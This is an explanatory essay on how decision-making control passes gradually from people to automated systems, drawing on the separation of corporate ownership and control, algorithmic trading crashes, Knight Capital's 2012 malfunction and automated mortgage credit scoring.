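Having more senior people approve changes doesn't solve this problem. The Straits Times reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The senior engineers may well catch more errors, but the rule also gives them more to review. The same article mentions an eight-month study of a US technology company where generative AI greatly increased productivity, along with fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making.

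Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that people should have to state their reasons or assumptions before they approve something important. This might counter cognitive surrender, since a buyer who had to explain an order for 400 kettles might discover that she couldn't. But it would take time, and Kopalnia Wiedzy reports no test of whether it works. A buyer under pressure could also ask another AI system to write the reasons for her.

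Some deference to software is sensible, because checking is not worth the effort once mistakes are rare and do little harm. Automation bias is a problem when a buyer's trust grows faster than the software's reliability, but the two cases look much the same from the outside.

Blame can make it harder to tell whether people or automated systems are making the decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a retailer with an automated ordering system buys 40,000 kettles by mistake, it may find that a buyer approved the order and send her for training. Its directors would then learn that a person had made an error, and could become more confident that people make the decisions.

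### Figures that improve as control shifts

Managers also rely on figures, but the usual measures of output, cost and speed often improve when software takes over, because the firm bought it to improve them. The *override rate*, the share of an automated system's recommendations that people reject or change, is hard to interpret because it can fall for two different reasons. The table assumes that the retailer's managers never reject a good order.

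| | Year 1 | Year 5, if the software improved | Year 5, if managers stopped looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad orders among the software's recommendations | 15% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Share of bad orders that managers catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Override rate | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Bad orders that go through | 3% | 0.5% | 8% |

The override rate falls from 12% to 2% whether the managers are as careful as ever or now miss four bad orders out of five. The retailer could find out which is happening by having someone recheck a sample of approved orders, but it is unlikely to pay for this while the results look good.

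The retailer's profits might not show the difference either. Suppose it places 10,000 orders a year and each bad one costs $200. If managers stop checking orders, 800 bad ones go through instead of 300, which costs another $100,000. But if the firm also saves $400,000 by employing fewer buyers, it is still $300,000 better off. Its directors would notice a problem only if they knew what profits would have been with careful managers.

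The savings mask the damage only while they are larger than it, and the savings from replacing buyers stop growing once there are no buyers left. If the software then got worse, the firm would see it in the accounts. The masking is most complete when the software is good at everything the firm measures. The directors are then right that the figures have improved, and any loss is in things that nobody records.

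### Who might notice anyway

People in a firm can notice a gradual loss of control if it starts to frustrate them, for instance when a manager wants to drop a supplier and finds that she can't get the software to do it. They can notice this without remembering how much control they used to have. The worry is more serious when the software keeps doing what managers would have wanted anyway, because then they have no frustration to react to.

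A slow change can be more striking when it is presented as a yes-or-no record instead of a graph. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people evidence of a warming climate either as a graph of temperatures or as a record of whether a lake froze each winter. The trends were equivalent, but people who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be greater. A firm could keep a similar record by noting each year whether its managers had rejected any of the software's ten largest orders. Seven "yes" entries followed by five "no" entries would be hard to overlook. However, Liu and colleagues think the lake record works partly by creating an illusion of a sudden shift, so the firm might also wrongly conclude that it had suddenly lost control in year eight.

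Over long periods, some people gain an advantage that a laboratory can't offer, because they spend time away and then return. They may take parental leave, move to another department and come back, or leave the firm and return as consultants. Someone who returns after two years remembers the old arrangement and sees the new one all at once, rather like the participants who saw a blank screen between two photographs. A newcomer who has never worked at a less automated firm has a harder task because she sees only the present, like the participants who tried to guess from a single photograph what the researchers would alter.

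Standards also have more opportunity to shift over a longer period. The students' idea of blue changed over several hundred dots, and a buyer could easily look at that many orders in a week or two. If her standards can shift that fast, a yearly review would miss the change unless the reviewers compared her judgements with a fixed set of old cases.

Auditors have the advantage of fixed standards, but they can apply only those standards. An auditor who checks whether every order has a manager's approval would find that it does, including the 72 orders that the buyer approved before lunch without reading. To learn more, the auditor would have to measure how long each approval took, or add a few obviously bad orders to the queue and see whether anyone stopped them. Airports could test their baggage screeners in the same way, with fake weapons.

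Suppliers and customers may notice the change first, because they deal with whoever or whatever makes the decision. When Amazon began to handle requests for its short-term sales through a portal, a brand's representative would have discovered on the first day that there was no longer a vendor manager to persuade. The representative had no particular reason to tell Amazon's directors, who had been trying to make this change for years.

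## How control of large companies passed from owners to managers

By about 1930, managers controlled many large American companies, although shareholders still had the legal right to elect the directors, who appoint and supervise managers. This is the best-documented earlier case of control moving while formal rights stayed in place. The comparison is limited because control passed to other people rather than to machines, but the records are good enough to test several of the argument's premises.

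### Why a shareholder's vote stopped mattering

At the end of 1929 the Pennsylvania Railroad had about 11.5 million shares. Its largest shareholder held 0.34% of them, the twenty largest together held 2.7%, and no director held as much as 0.1%, according to *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* by the economist Gardiner Means (1931).

At the annual election of directors, a shareholder in such a company could stay at home, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign a *proxy*, a form that gave her vote to a committee the managers had selected. Whichever she chose, the managers could more or less pick the directors, and so their own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope chooses the cardinals who elect his successor.

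Trying to replace the directors was rarely worth the expense for a shareholder. Suppose she owned $5,000 of a company worth $500 million and believed that better directors would raise its value by 10%. She would gain $500. If it cost 10 cents to write to each of 100,000 other shareholders, she would spend $10,000 and lose money even if she were certain to win. The managers could charge their own letters to the company. If those letters also cost $10,000, her share of the bill would be 10 cents.

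Managers also knew much more about the business than shareholders did. A shareholder with $500 at stake had little reason to spend weeks studying a railway's accounts, so she kept formal authority while the managers, who already understood the accounts, made the decisions.

*Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) describes the many separate decisions that dispersed share ownership. Between 1897 and 1903, a wave of mergers combined competing family firms into national companies, and the families took cash or shares for their controlling stakes. During the First World War, the US government sharply raised taxes on high incomes, so rich people moved money out of shares and into investments with tax advantages. Campaigns to sell war bonds encouraged middle-class people to invest in securities, and many went on to buy shares. By one estimate, half a million Americans owned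 shares in 1900, 2 million in 1920 and 10 million in 1930. The buyers and sellers had sensible reasons, and hardly any of them were trying to decide who should run the companies. This fits very well with the argument's second premise, that each step has a good justification for whoever takes it.

### Counting companies without a controlling owner

Gardiner Means defined control as the actual power to choose most of a company's directors, regardless of who owned the shares. He then sorted the 200 largest American non-financial companies by who held that power at the end of 1929. Together, these companies held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth.

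| Type of control | Who chose the directors | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | A small group with about 80% or more of the shares | 6% | 4% |
| Majority ownership | A small group with more than half | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | A group with a small investment and special voting power | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | A group with a large minority stake, usually above 20% | 23% | 14% |
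| Management control | The managers, because no owner had a large enough stake | 44% | 58% |

The remaining 1% were bankrupt. The most common legal device was a chain of companies, each owning a controlling stake in the next. If someone owns just over half of one company, and that company owns just over half of a second, they control the second with about a quarter of the investment. Each further link halves that fraction. The Van Sweringen brothers used such a chain to control eight railways with assets of over $2 billion through an investment of less than $20 million.

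The 44% figure is much less reliable than it looks. Means had reasonably reliable information for almost two thirds of the companies. For the others he used newspaper reports and sometimes "street knowledge", and he admitted that many of the percentages rested on "careful guesses". He also counted a company as management-controlled if its main shareholder was another company that managers controlled. This is reasonable, since no owner controlled either company, but it raises the total. Cheffins and Bank point out that only 21 of the 200 companies counted as management-controlled simply because no shareholder had 20% or more of the votes.

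Better data soon supported him. From 1935 American companies had to report the shares held by directors, officers and anyone who owned at least 10%. The economist R. A. Gordon used these reports to re-examine 155 of the 200 companies. He found that these shareholders together owned an average of 18% of a company's shares, and less than 10% at 86 of the companies.

Even a large shareholder might not know whether he was in control until someone challenged him. Means recounts that John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana and had dominated it for years, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and would not let him use the company's machinery for collecting proxy votes. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders himself, and both men claimed a majority four days before the 1929 election. Rockefeller won with 65% of the votes cast, but about three quarters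 of his votes came from other people's shares. He would have lost if the holders of roughly 14% of the company's shares had switched sides. Means thought someone with less money and prestige might well have lost control with the same stake.

Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made these findings famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). James Burnham went much further in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), claiming that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class across the industrial world, in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany as well as the United States. The economist Paul Sweezy replied the next year in an article calling this revolution an illusion.

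### When it happened, if it did

Berle and Means believed that companies of the early nineteenth century had few shareholders, who attended meetings and whose votes counted. In *When Did Ownership Separate from Control?*, Hilt (2007) checked this against the records of an 1823 New York tax, for which companies had to list their shareholders. He found that ownership and control had already separated to a significant extent in the 1820s. The average company had 74 shareholders, and the average bank had 252.

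However, few if any of these companies were under management control in Means's sense. At the 51 companies whose directors Hilt could identify, the directors controlled an average of 42% of the shares and 39% of the votes. Large shareholders who were not directors had only 7% of the votes. Small shareholders therefore had little control, but the people in control were usually big investors. Some directors also improperly increased their share of the votes. At the Tradesmen's Insurance Company, the directors put 1,582 shares that nobody had paid for into a trust and voted them along with 511 others, which gave them 52% of the total.

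Small investors of the time had some protection against this. Most turnpike companies gave shareholders one vote for each of their first ten shares and one for every five after that, so someone with 100 shares had 28 votes. Turnpike directors held 28% of the shares on average but only 19% of the votes. By 1900 most companies had replaced such rules with one vote per share. A company that wants to limit how much control any one party can gather might therefore need to stop later managers from removing the limit.

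Historians also disagree about who controlled large companies in 1900. Leslie Hannah argues that rich families still dominated American business then and that Britain had gone much further in separating ownership from control. Cheffins and Bank think he overstates this, partly because only five of the 40 large American companies in one sample from that time had a majority owner. Alfred Chandler thinks the crucial change was complete by the First World War. But a government committee that studied the 200 largest companies of 1938 concluded that shareholders still controlled most of them, usually through minority stakes.

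Researchers can disagree about who controls the same companies, as that committee and Gordon did. Gordon excluded 24 companies that other companies owned or ran. Of the remaining 176, the committee had found a dominant group of shareholders in 118, or about two thirds. Gordon thought that a small, compact group controlled probably less than a third of the 176, because many of the committee's groups combined two or more families or companies that might not act together.

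The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin revived the dispute in 1974. He suggested that the separation of ownership and control might be a widely accepted "pseudofact", and that capitalists could still be deeply involved in corporate decisions. Researchers can easily overlook family control if they count shareholders one at a time. For example, ten cousins who each own 2% of a company look like minor investors, but if they vote together they have 20%. Philip Burch, who relied mainly on the financial press and business directories, had concluded two years earlier that families probably controlled 43% of 300 large industrial companies. His method could detect such family groups, but it could also wrongly infer control from a famous surname.

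Researchers also chose different thresholds for control. Robert Larner treated a 10% stake as enough and found no controlling owner at 85% of the 200 largest companies of 1963. Pedersen and Tabb used 5%, counted the combined shares of a company's managers as a block, and studied a larger group of companies from 1970. They found that only 15% of those companies had no controlling owner.

The change that Berle and Means described had gone much less far in most other countries. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999) examined who ultimately owned large companies in 27 wealthy economies. Families or the state typically controlled these companies, except in economies where the law protected shareholders very well. Founders there can presumably sell their shares more safely, because the law will protect whatever stake they keep. The United States result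 agrees with Berle and Means, since 16 of the 20 largest companies had no shareholder with 10% or more. The comparison weakens any claim that growth and competition must take control away from owners, because companies grew and competed in all these economies.

Holderness (2009), in *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, doubts that the United States is an exception. In his sample of American public companies, 96% had at least one shareholder with 5% or more, and these large shareholders together owned 39% of the shares on average. Cheffins and Bank reply that his sample contained many small companies, where large stakes are more common. They also cite a study by Marco Becht, which found that 49% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had no shareholder that large. It is strange that the two studies disagree about the 1990s, when the law required companies to disclose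 such stakes. Holderness collected his figures by hand from official filings, while Becht used a commercial database, so one of them may have had worse data.

More than ninety years after Means's article, researchers have variously dated the separation to the 1820s, around 1900 and the 1920s, or doubted that it happened. This partly supports the claim that such shifts have no clear transition point. Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect records, because they would not show how large a shareholding counts as control. In a study of the 500 largest American public companies using 1996 data, 39% had a controlling owner if the threshold was 10% of the shares, and 14% if it was 20%. But better records might well settle other questions, such as what happened in 1900, or whether Holderness or Becht counted correctly.

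The dispute is also mostly about a whole economy, which can change gradually even if each company in it changes on a known day. If Stewart had won his election, Means would have said that managers controlled Standard Oil of Indiana, and a historian could have given the date. Families who sold their firms in the great merger wave signed contracts on particular days. The history is therefore much better evidence that control of an industry can change without an agreed date than that control of a single company can.

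### Who noticed

Many people noticed the change long before anyone measured it. In 1908 the New York Times reported an enormous increase in the number of shareholders. In 1914 the journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that managers were on salary and "divorced from ownership", which he called an astounding change. A majority owner had controlled the meatpacking company Armour in 1900, but in 1924 its president said that the ownership of big business was rapidly becoming decentralised and that big business wanted this.

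But Means wrote that the managers of many companies would be "puzzled to answer" the question of who controlled their company, especially where several groups shared power through a mix of shares, personal influence and useful connections. This is one researcher's impression and not a survey, but it is some of the best historical support for the argument's third premise, that the things participants watch do not show who has control. It also suggests a more precise version of the premise, that people may recognise a trend across an economy and still be unable to tell how far it has gone in their own company.

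Means could measure the trend because much of the evidence was public. Financial directories listed holding companies and non-voting shares, and a committee of Congress had used brokers' records to find the real owners of railway shares. He had to guess where such records were missing, as they were for many industrial companies. An outside researcher trying to count the decisions software makes inside firms would have far less evidence, since companies publish hardly anything comparable.

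The debate was followed by changes in the law. Disclosure rules were introduced in 1935, and from 1942 companies that asked shareholders for proxies had to publish similar information. In 1977 regulators lowered the threshold for reporting large outside shareholders from 10% to 5%. The reference publisher EBSCO credits Berle and Means's book with leading to much of modern corporate regulation. This may overstate the book's influence, because the stock market crash of 1929 would probably have led to new securities laws anyway.

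### What owners won back, and from whom

Shareholders could regain control because they never lost the right to vote. In 1929, for example, shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain voted out its managers. Hostile takeovers later gave owners more power, since a buyer who disliked a company's managers could purchase a majority of the shares and replace them. The threat of a takeover also gave managers at other companies a reason to keep their shareholders happy.

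Ownership also became more concentrated as people invested through institutions. According to Cheffins and Bank, mutual funds, pension funds and insurance companies held 18% of American shares in 1970 and 47% in 2008. A few large funds can organise a revolt more easily than 100,000 individuals can, but they do not always want to. Banks that managed shares for customers usually sold them when a company disappointed, instead of voting against its managers. This habit is known as the "Wall Street rule".

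This recovery is also incomplete because a saver whose pension fund owns part of a railway does not choose the railway's directors. The fund's managers vote on the saver's behalf, and the saver may have as little influence over them as small shareholders once had over the railway's proxy committee. If researchers traced control to its ultimate holder, as Means did with chains of companies, they might describe much of this recovery as control passing from one set of managers to another.

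Everyone in this history was human. Salaried managers needed incomes and reputations, lived among other people, and eventually retired. They also had legal duties to the company, and shareholders could sue them. When shareholders did replace a railway's managers, they could hire others who knew how to run one.

Mizruchi (2004), in *Berle and Means revisited*, stresses that Berle and Means feared a powerful class of managers insulated from the public as well as from shareholders, and thought it could threaten American democracy. If they were right to worry about managers who had families, neighbours and legal duties, there is more reason to worry about software that has none of these. But the comparison cannot show how much more, because human managers still needed workers, customers and successors while they were gaining control.

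## How trading and lending decisions passed to algorithms

The owners of large American companies lost control to other people, but in stock trading and mortgage lending, software took over decisions that traders and loan officers used to make. Both changes took decades and ended in public failures that led regulators and researchers to find out what had happened.

### A formula for selling

By the mid-1980s, large American investors were using computers for *programme trading*, which means buying or selling a whole basket of shares at once. Some pension funds also used *portfolio insurance*, in which they followed a formula for selling as prices fell, to limit their losses.

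In a simple version, a fund has $100 million, and its managers never want it to have less than $90 million. They keep five times the difference, or $50 million, in shares and the rest in something safer. If shares fall by 4%, the fund loses $2 million and the difference shrinks to $8 million. The formula now allows only $40 million in shares. The fund still has $48 million in shares, so it sells $8 million of them.

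This is prudent for one fund. But if a thousand funds of this size do it, a 4% fall leads to sales of $8 billion, which may push prices down further and trigger more selling under the formula. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, its largest ever one-day percentage fall. Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed, but the funds that relied on it could not sell at close to the prices they had counted on.

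People still carried out many of these sales. Traders in a crowded Chicago pit shouted orders for *futures* on a share index, contracts that let a fund bet against the whole market without selling each share. The formula had largely taken over the decision to sell, but someone watching only the pit would have thought people were in charge.

### How much trading is automated

The move from trading floors to computers included public events that nobody in the industry could have missed. In 1997 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched the E-mini, a small futures contract that people could trade only electronically, and in 2015 it closed most of its futures pits. When COVID-19 closed the floor of the New York Stock Exchange in March 2020, shares kept trading without it for two months.

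The share of trading that software handles is harder to establish. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) collects estimates for *high-frequency trading*, in which firms' programs buy and sell by themselves within fractions of a second. These estimates range from 26% to 61% of American share trading between 2006 and 2018, with a peak during the financial crisis of 2008–2009. For all algorithmic trading, the paper cites a figure of 92% in 2019, with human brokers trading the other 8% through computer systems. All these figures are second-hand and vary with the definition used.

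Even if accurate, the 92% figure would be a poor measure of who is in control. A fund manager might spend a month deciding to buy a million shares and then use an algorithm to split the purchase into thousands of small orders. All of that volume counts as algorithmic, although a person chose what to buy and the software chose only when to buy it. High-frequency programs decide whether to trade at all, so their share of the volume is a better measure of how many decisions people have handed over.

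*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) notes that high-frequency trading's share of the American market stagnated after the financial crisis, possibly because firms were competing with one another for smaller profits. A commercial feedback loop can therefore weaken even if nobody resists it, because firms may gain less from automating once all their rivals have done so.

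### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by almost 1,000 points and then quickly recovered. Some shares briefly lost nearly all their value, and others rose more than a thousandfold.

The American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), concluded that one large sale had triggered the May 6 flash crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect its shares against a fall. It could have sold them in a single block, asked a broker to handle the sale or managed it manually. Instead, it used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

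To sell 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes at that rate, the algorithm needed the market to trade about 42,000 contracts a minute. At half that volume, the sale would have taken 40 minutes. A rule like this slows sales in a quiet market, but it speeds them up in a panic, because volume rises then too. If other programs buy the contracts and immediately pass them on to one another, volume goes up and the algorithm sells faster, even though hardly anyone wants to keep the contracts.

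The regulators' final report similarly warned that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price. It also warned that the interaction between programs that carry out orders and programs that trade for profit could "quickly erode liquidity". The blog post *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010) reprints these lessons. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* adds that some participants withdrew from the market, and that some securities then traded at absurd prices.

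People noticed the crash at once. The SEC (2010) and the CFTC jointly promised that day to investigate, but they did not publish their full explanation of the event, which lasted minutes, until 30 September, almost five months later. After a similar episode in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014, investigators found no single clear cause. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* reports that interactions between algorithms in both crashes made it difficult to isolate the role of any one trader or firm.

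The seller in 2010 knew what its own algorithm would do because the rule was simple, but it apparently did not know how hundreds of other programs would react. No single firm was in a position to know that. Unlike the retailer's manager, who could check an order for kettles, a trading firm could not learn how the market would behave even by checking every line of its own software.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

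Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces this to changes made over nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
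- In 2005 it moved the part of that code that counted completed trades and told the software when to stop. It did not test Power Peg again.
- In July 2012 it reused the old on-switch for a new feature. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and no colleague checked his work.

When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg back on, and it no longer stopped when it should have. Knight was trying to fill 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, and unintentionally bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion.

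From about 8 a.m. the firm's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9.30, senior employees saw an enormous position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and could not block orders. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers start Power Peg too.

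Knight clearly failed the counterfactual test for 45 minutes, because everyone there wanted the trading to stop and it continued. Staff could have stopped it by disconnecting the system from the market. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate for at least a year before the episode, since a new market access rule took effect in July 2011. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls before the rule took effect and judged them sufficient. Later reviews did not consider what would happen if this part of the software malfunctioned, and some employees thought a review only had to confirm that controls existed. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks mistakenly generated prices from test data. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others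 could fail in a similar way.

These reviews are good evidence that people can look for a loss of control and not find it, but weaker evidence for the gradual transfer of decisions, because Knight never chose to let Power Peg decide anything. The trades came from a bug, which was very hard to overlook once it had lost the firm $460 million in one morning. If the same software had traded slightly too much each day at a small profit, Knight might have run it for years.

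### A transition at 650 milliseconds

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) claim to have found a sharp boundary between markets that people influence and markets that only machines influence. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast crashes and spikes. An event counted if the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, about twelve per trading day.

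The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second fitted a *power law*, in which doubling the size of an event always makes it rarer by the same factor. Price changes over longer periods often follow this pattern. The fit broke down abruptly when Johnson and colleagues included shorter events. They describe a new "all-machine phase" for crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than 950. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, so they infer that people are too slow to affect events shorter than that.

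Their explanation is a model of crowding in which each trader picks a strategy based on the last *m* price movements, up or down. There are 2^(*m*+1) possible strategies. If 100 traders look back over nine movements, they have 1,024 strategies and seldom use the same one. If they look back over only three, they have 16, so about six traders share each strategy and unintentionally buy or sell together. Very fast programs have to be simple, which makes crowding more likely. With crowding, the typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders, so four times as many traders make it four times as large, whereas without crowding it would only about double.

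This transition is between short and long events rather than between earlier and later years, although the title of the 2013 journal version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, could suggest a date. Johnson and colleagues fitted their curves to events from all six years together. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) likewise places their transition at a time scale of about one second. No person can react to a price within 200 milliseconds, so trading at that speed has been automated for as long as machines have been fast enough to do it. The same market might still follow human decisions over a week. Even if the finding is correct, it does not identify a day on which people lost control.

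Critics also doubt that fast programs reacting to one another cause these events. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blame regulation and the splitting of trade among many exchanges, and particularly the aggressive use of *intermarket sweep orders*. An exchange carries out these orders at once, without checking whether another exchange has a better price. Braun and colleagues report that Golub and colleagues traced about 68% of events to such orders.

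Braun and colleagues examined 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%. Suppose 500 shares are on sale at $100 and the next offer is $101. A single order for 600 shares raises the price by 1%, and it counts as many separate trades if it is filled from many small offers. Goldman Sachs shares, which had gaps like this between offers, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple shares, which had very few gaps, had nine. They conclude that their data do not support the all-machine account, because a human trader could have placed these orders. An algorithm could also have placed them, and the data recorded times only to the nearest second.

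Henrichs and colleagues repeated the work with finer data and found 526 events in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014, and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. Part of the increase came from one unusual day, 28 January 2021, when American Airlines shares alone had 444 events while speculators were fighting over several companies' shares. Most events happened just after the market's main session opened or closed, when there tend to be fewer offers. The patterns looked much the same in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, so Henrichs and colleagues argue that thin markets cause these events regardless of who is trading.

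This is a fairly good reason to doubt the crowding explanation, but by their own figures, high-frequency trading peaked during the financial crisis, so 2007–2008 cannot stand in for a market run by people. A better comparison would need data from the 1980s or early 1990s. The two studies also come from the same research group.

These events were a surprising discovery in 2010, but traders have since grown used to them, whatever their cause. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* says that about a dozen still occurred every day in the American market, and that many participants had stopped tracking them because they happened "so frequently".

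### How a credit score became a decision

Before the 1990s, loan officers decided whether Americans got mortgages, using written guidelines and a good deal of personal judgement. Credit card issuers and lenders of small loans already used a *FICO score*, a number from the company Fair, Isaac that ranks people by how likely they are to fail to repay.

The FICO credit score entered mortgage lending through Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, which gives them money to lend again. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes how Freddie Mac adopted the score in 1995 as it automated its assessment of loans. Freddie Mac wanted lenders across the country to judge risk consistently.

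The trade press reported the shift to credit scoring openly, so a loan officer who read it would have known that her judgement was going to count for less, and why. American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Sees Wider Use of Credit Scoring* reported that Freddie Mac and its larger counterpart, Fannie Mae, endorsed scoring in 1995. In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, the executive Ann Schnare explained the reasons. She said the old guidelines were not good at letting an applicant's strengths make up for a weakness, or at recognising when several modest risks added up to a bad loan, and a statistical approach could do both.

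It is harder to say when the score stopped being advice. Lenders did not need to order loan officers to obey it, because a bank that trusted its officer's judgement and lent to an applicant with a low score might be unable to sell the loan. Bhide (2017) adds that American rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on scores. Credit-rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's also began to use scores to judge bundles of mortgages that private investors bought. By then, people who would never meet the borrower could use the score but had no use for a loan officer's good opinion. Records of how often officers overruled the software would help to date the change, although override rates are hard to interpret.

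Lenders also gradually moved from deciding whether to lend to someone to deciding what interest rate to charge, based mainly on the person's credit score. Poon calls the older practice "control by screening", because lenders tried to keep bad risks out. Scores made possible what she calls "control by risk". A bank that once refused everybody with a score below 660 could now offer 6% interest at 720, 7% at 660 and 9% at 600.

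Poon argues that this is how private investors came to finance *subprime* mortgages, loans to people whom the old system would have turned away. Freddie Mac's managers were attentive and had tried to gain more control over how lenders measured risk. In doing so, they helped create a common measure that let other investors do without Freddie Mac. This case fits the argument about unnoticed transfer better than anything at Amazon, because the organisation that promoted the automation was among those that lost influence.

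### The same score for a different borrower

Researchers disagree about how automated lending affected the economy. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* finds that Freddie Mac's system increased lending at high loan-to-income ratios by about 18%, and estimates that the new lending standards can explain more than half of the growth in American house prices between 1993 and 2002. Areas where lenders adopted Freddie Mac's system early had an early housing boom. That system introduced new statistical rules, whereas early versions of Fannie Mae's rival system applied the existing manual rules by computer. The change in the rules therefore seems to have mattered more than the use of a computer.

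*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* is more favourable, concluding that the new systems mostly improved lending and that looser requirements did not cause the rapid rise in house prices in the 2000s. These findings can both be true because they largely concern different decades.

The scores misled people in a way no individual lender could easily see. University of Michigan News' *Subprime mortgage crisis* reports research by Rajan and colleagues on why statistical models badly underestimated defaults. The models were built on data from a time when lenders behaved differently. Suppose 100 people have the same score. A careful loan officer interviews them all and turns down the 40 who seem least reliable, perhaps because their jobs are about to end. Later, her bank sells its loans to investors who look only at scores, so it stops paying for interviews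 and lends to everyone.

| | With interviews | With the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people the officer would accept | 60 | 60 |
| Defaults among them (5%) | 3 | 3 |
| Loans to people she would turn down | 0 | 40 |
| Defaults among them (20%) | 0 | 8 |
| Overall default rate | 5% | 11% |

A model based on the first column would predict a 5% default rate and be wrong by more than half. The borrowers have the same scores, calculated with the same formula. The score had worked partly because loan officers still checked what it left out, and lenders stopped those checks because they trusted the score.

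Credit scores also connected firms that thought they were acting independently. Limn's *systemic risk in consumer finance* describes how this became visible when lenders cut back on credit. For example, a woman might owe $3,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. Her bank becomes worried about risk and lowers the limit to $4,000, so she is now using 75% of her available credit instead of 30%. That lowers her score, although she has not missed a payment. A second lender sees the lower score and raises her interest rate. Each lender's decision is defensible on its own, but together they make her more likely to miss a payment.

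People in the industry had known throughout that software was assessing mortgages, but far fewer seem to have understood how its use had changed what everyone else was doing. The extent of the change became clear only when borrowers stopped paying, more than a decade after Freddie Mac adopted the score. Default rates on subprime loans rose sharply at the end of 2006, and within months major lenders had gone bankrupt.

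### Emergency brakes

Regulators and exchanges responded to the trading failures with new rules. In 1988, after the previous year's crash, American exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, which pause all trading when prices fall too far. After the flash crash, they cancelled some of that day's trades and limited how far prices could move within a short period. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed the firm's financial limits.

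A circuit breaker halts trading when it detects a large price movement, even if nobody knows which program is at fault. The halt gives people time to think, which they do not have while software is making 1,500 trades a second. But people exercise most of this control in advance, when they choose the threshold, and the halt itself is carried out by another automatic system.

These rules have had mixed results. The market access rule was already in force when Knight's software malfunctioned, and Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate about the firm's controls less than five months earlier. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, much less than the firm had already lost. Braun and colleagues cite research that found that such interventions had limited effect, and mention another large flash crash in February 2018. Golub and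 colleagues' work suggests that some regulation may have contributed to the smaller crashes.

Lending is much harder to protect with a circuit breaker. A share price can collapse in five minutes, but a bad mortgage may take years to default, and until then it looks like a good one. The retailer with automated purchasing has a similar problem. A circuit breaker could easily block an order for 40,000 kettles, but if the software had ordered a sensible number for five years while the buyers forgot how to do so themselves, there would be no sudden change to trigger it.

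## Whether control can be taken back

A retailer whose buyers have left purchasing to software for five years can return to human buying whenever it likes, provided the buyers can still do the job. If they can't, the retailer depends on the software, however many other decisions its managers still make. The *point of no return* is the moment after which people could no longer take control back without intolerable loss or disruption. It can come before the transition point, when people stop controlling a set of decisions, or long after it.

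Suppose software makes 950 of the 1,000 kinds of decision at one firm, but every three months the staff switch it off and run the business by hand for a week. They control little from day to day but could take back nearly all the decisions. A second firm has automated only 300 kinds of decision, but these include the sales forecasts that everyone else's work starts from, and the people who used to make the forecasts have retired. Its staff still make the other 700 kinds of decision, but they may already be unable to take back the 300 that were automated.

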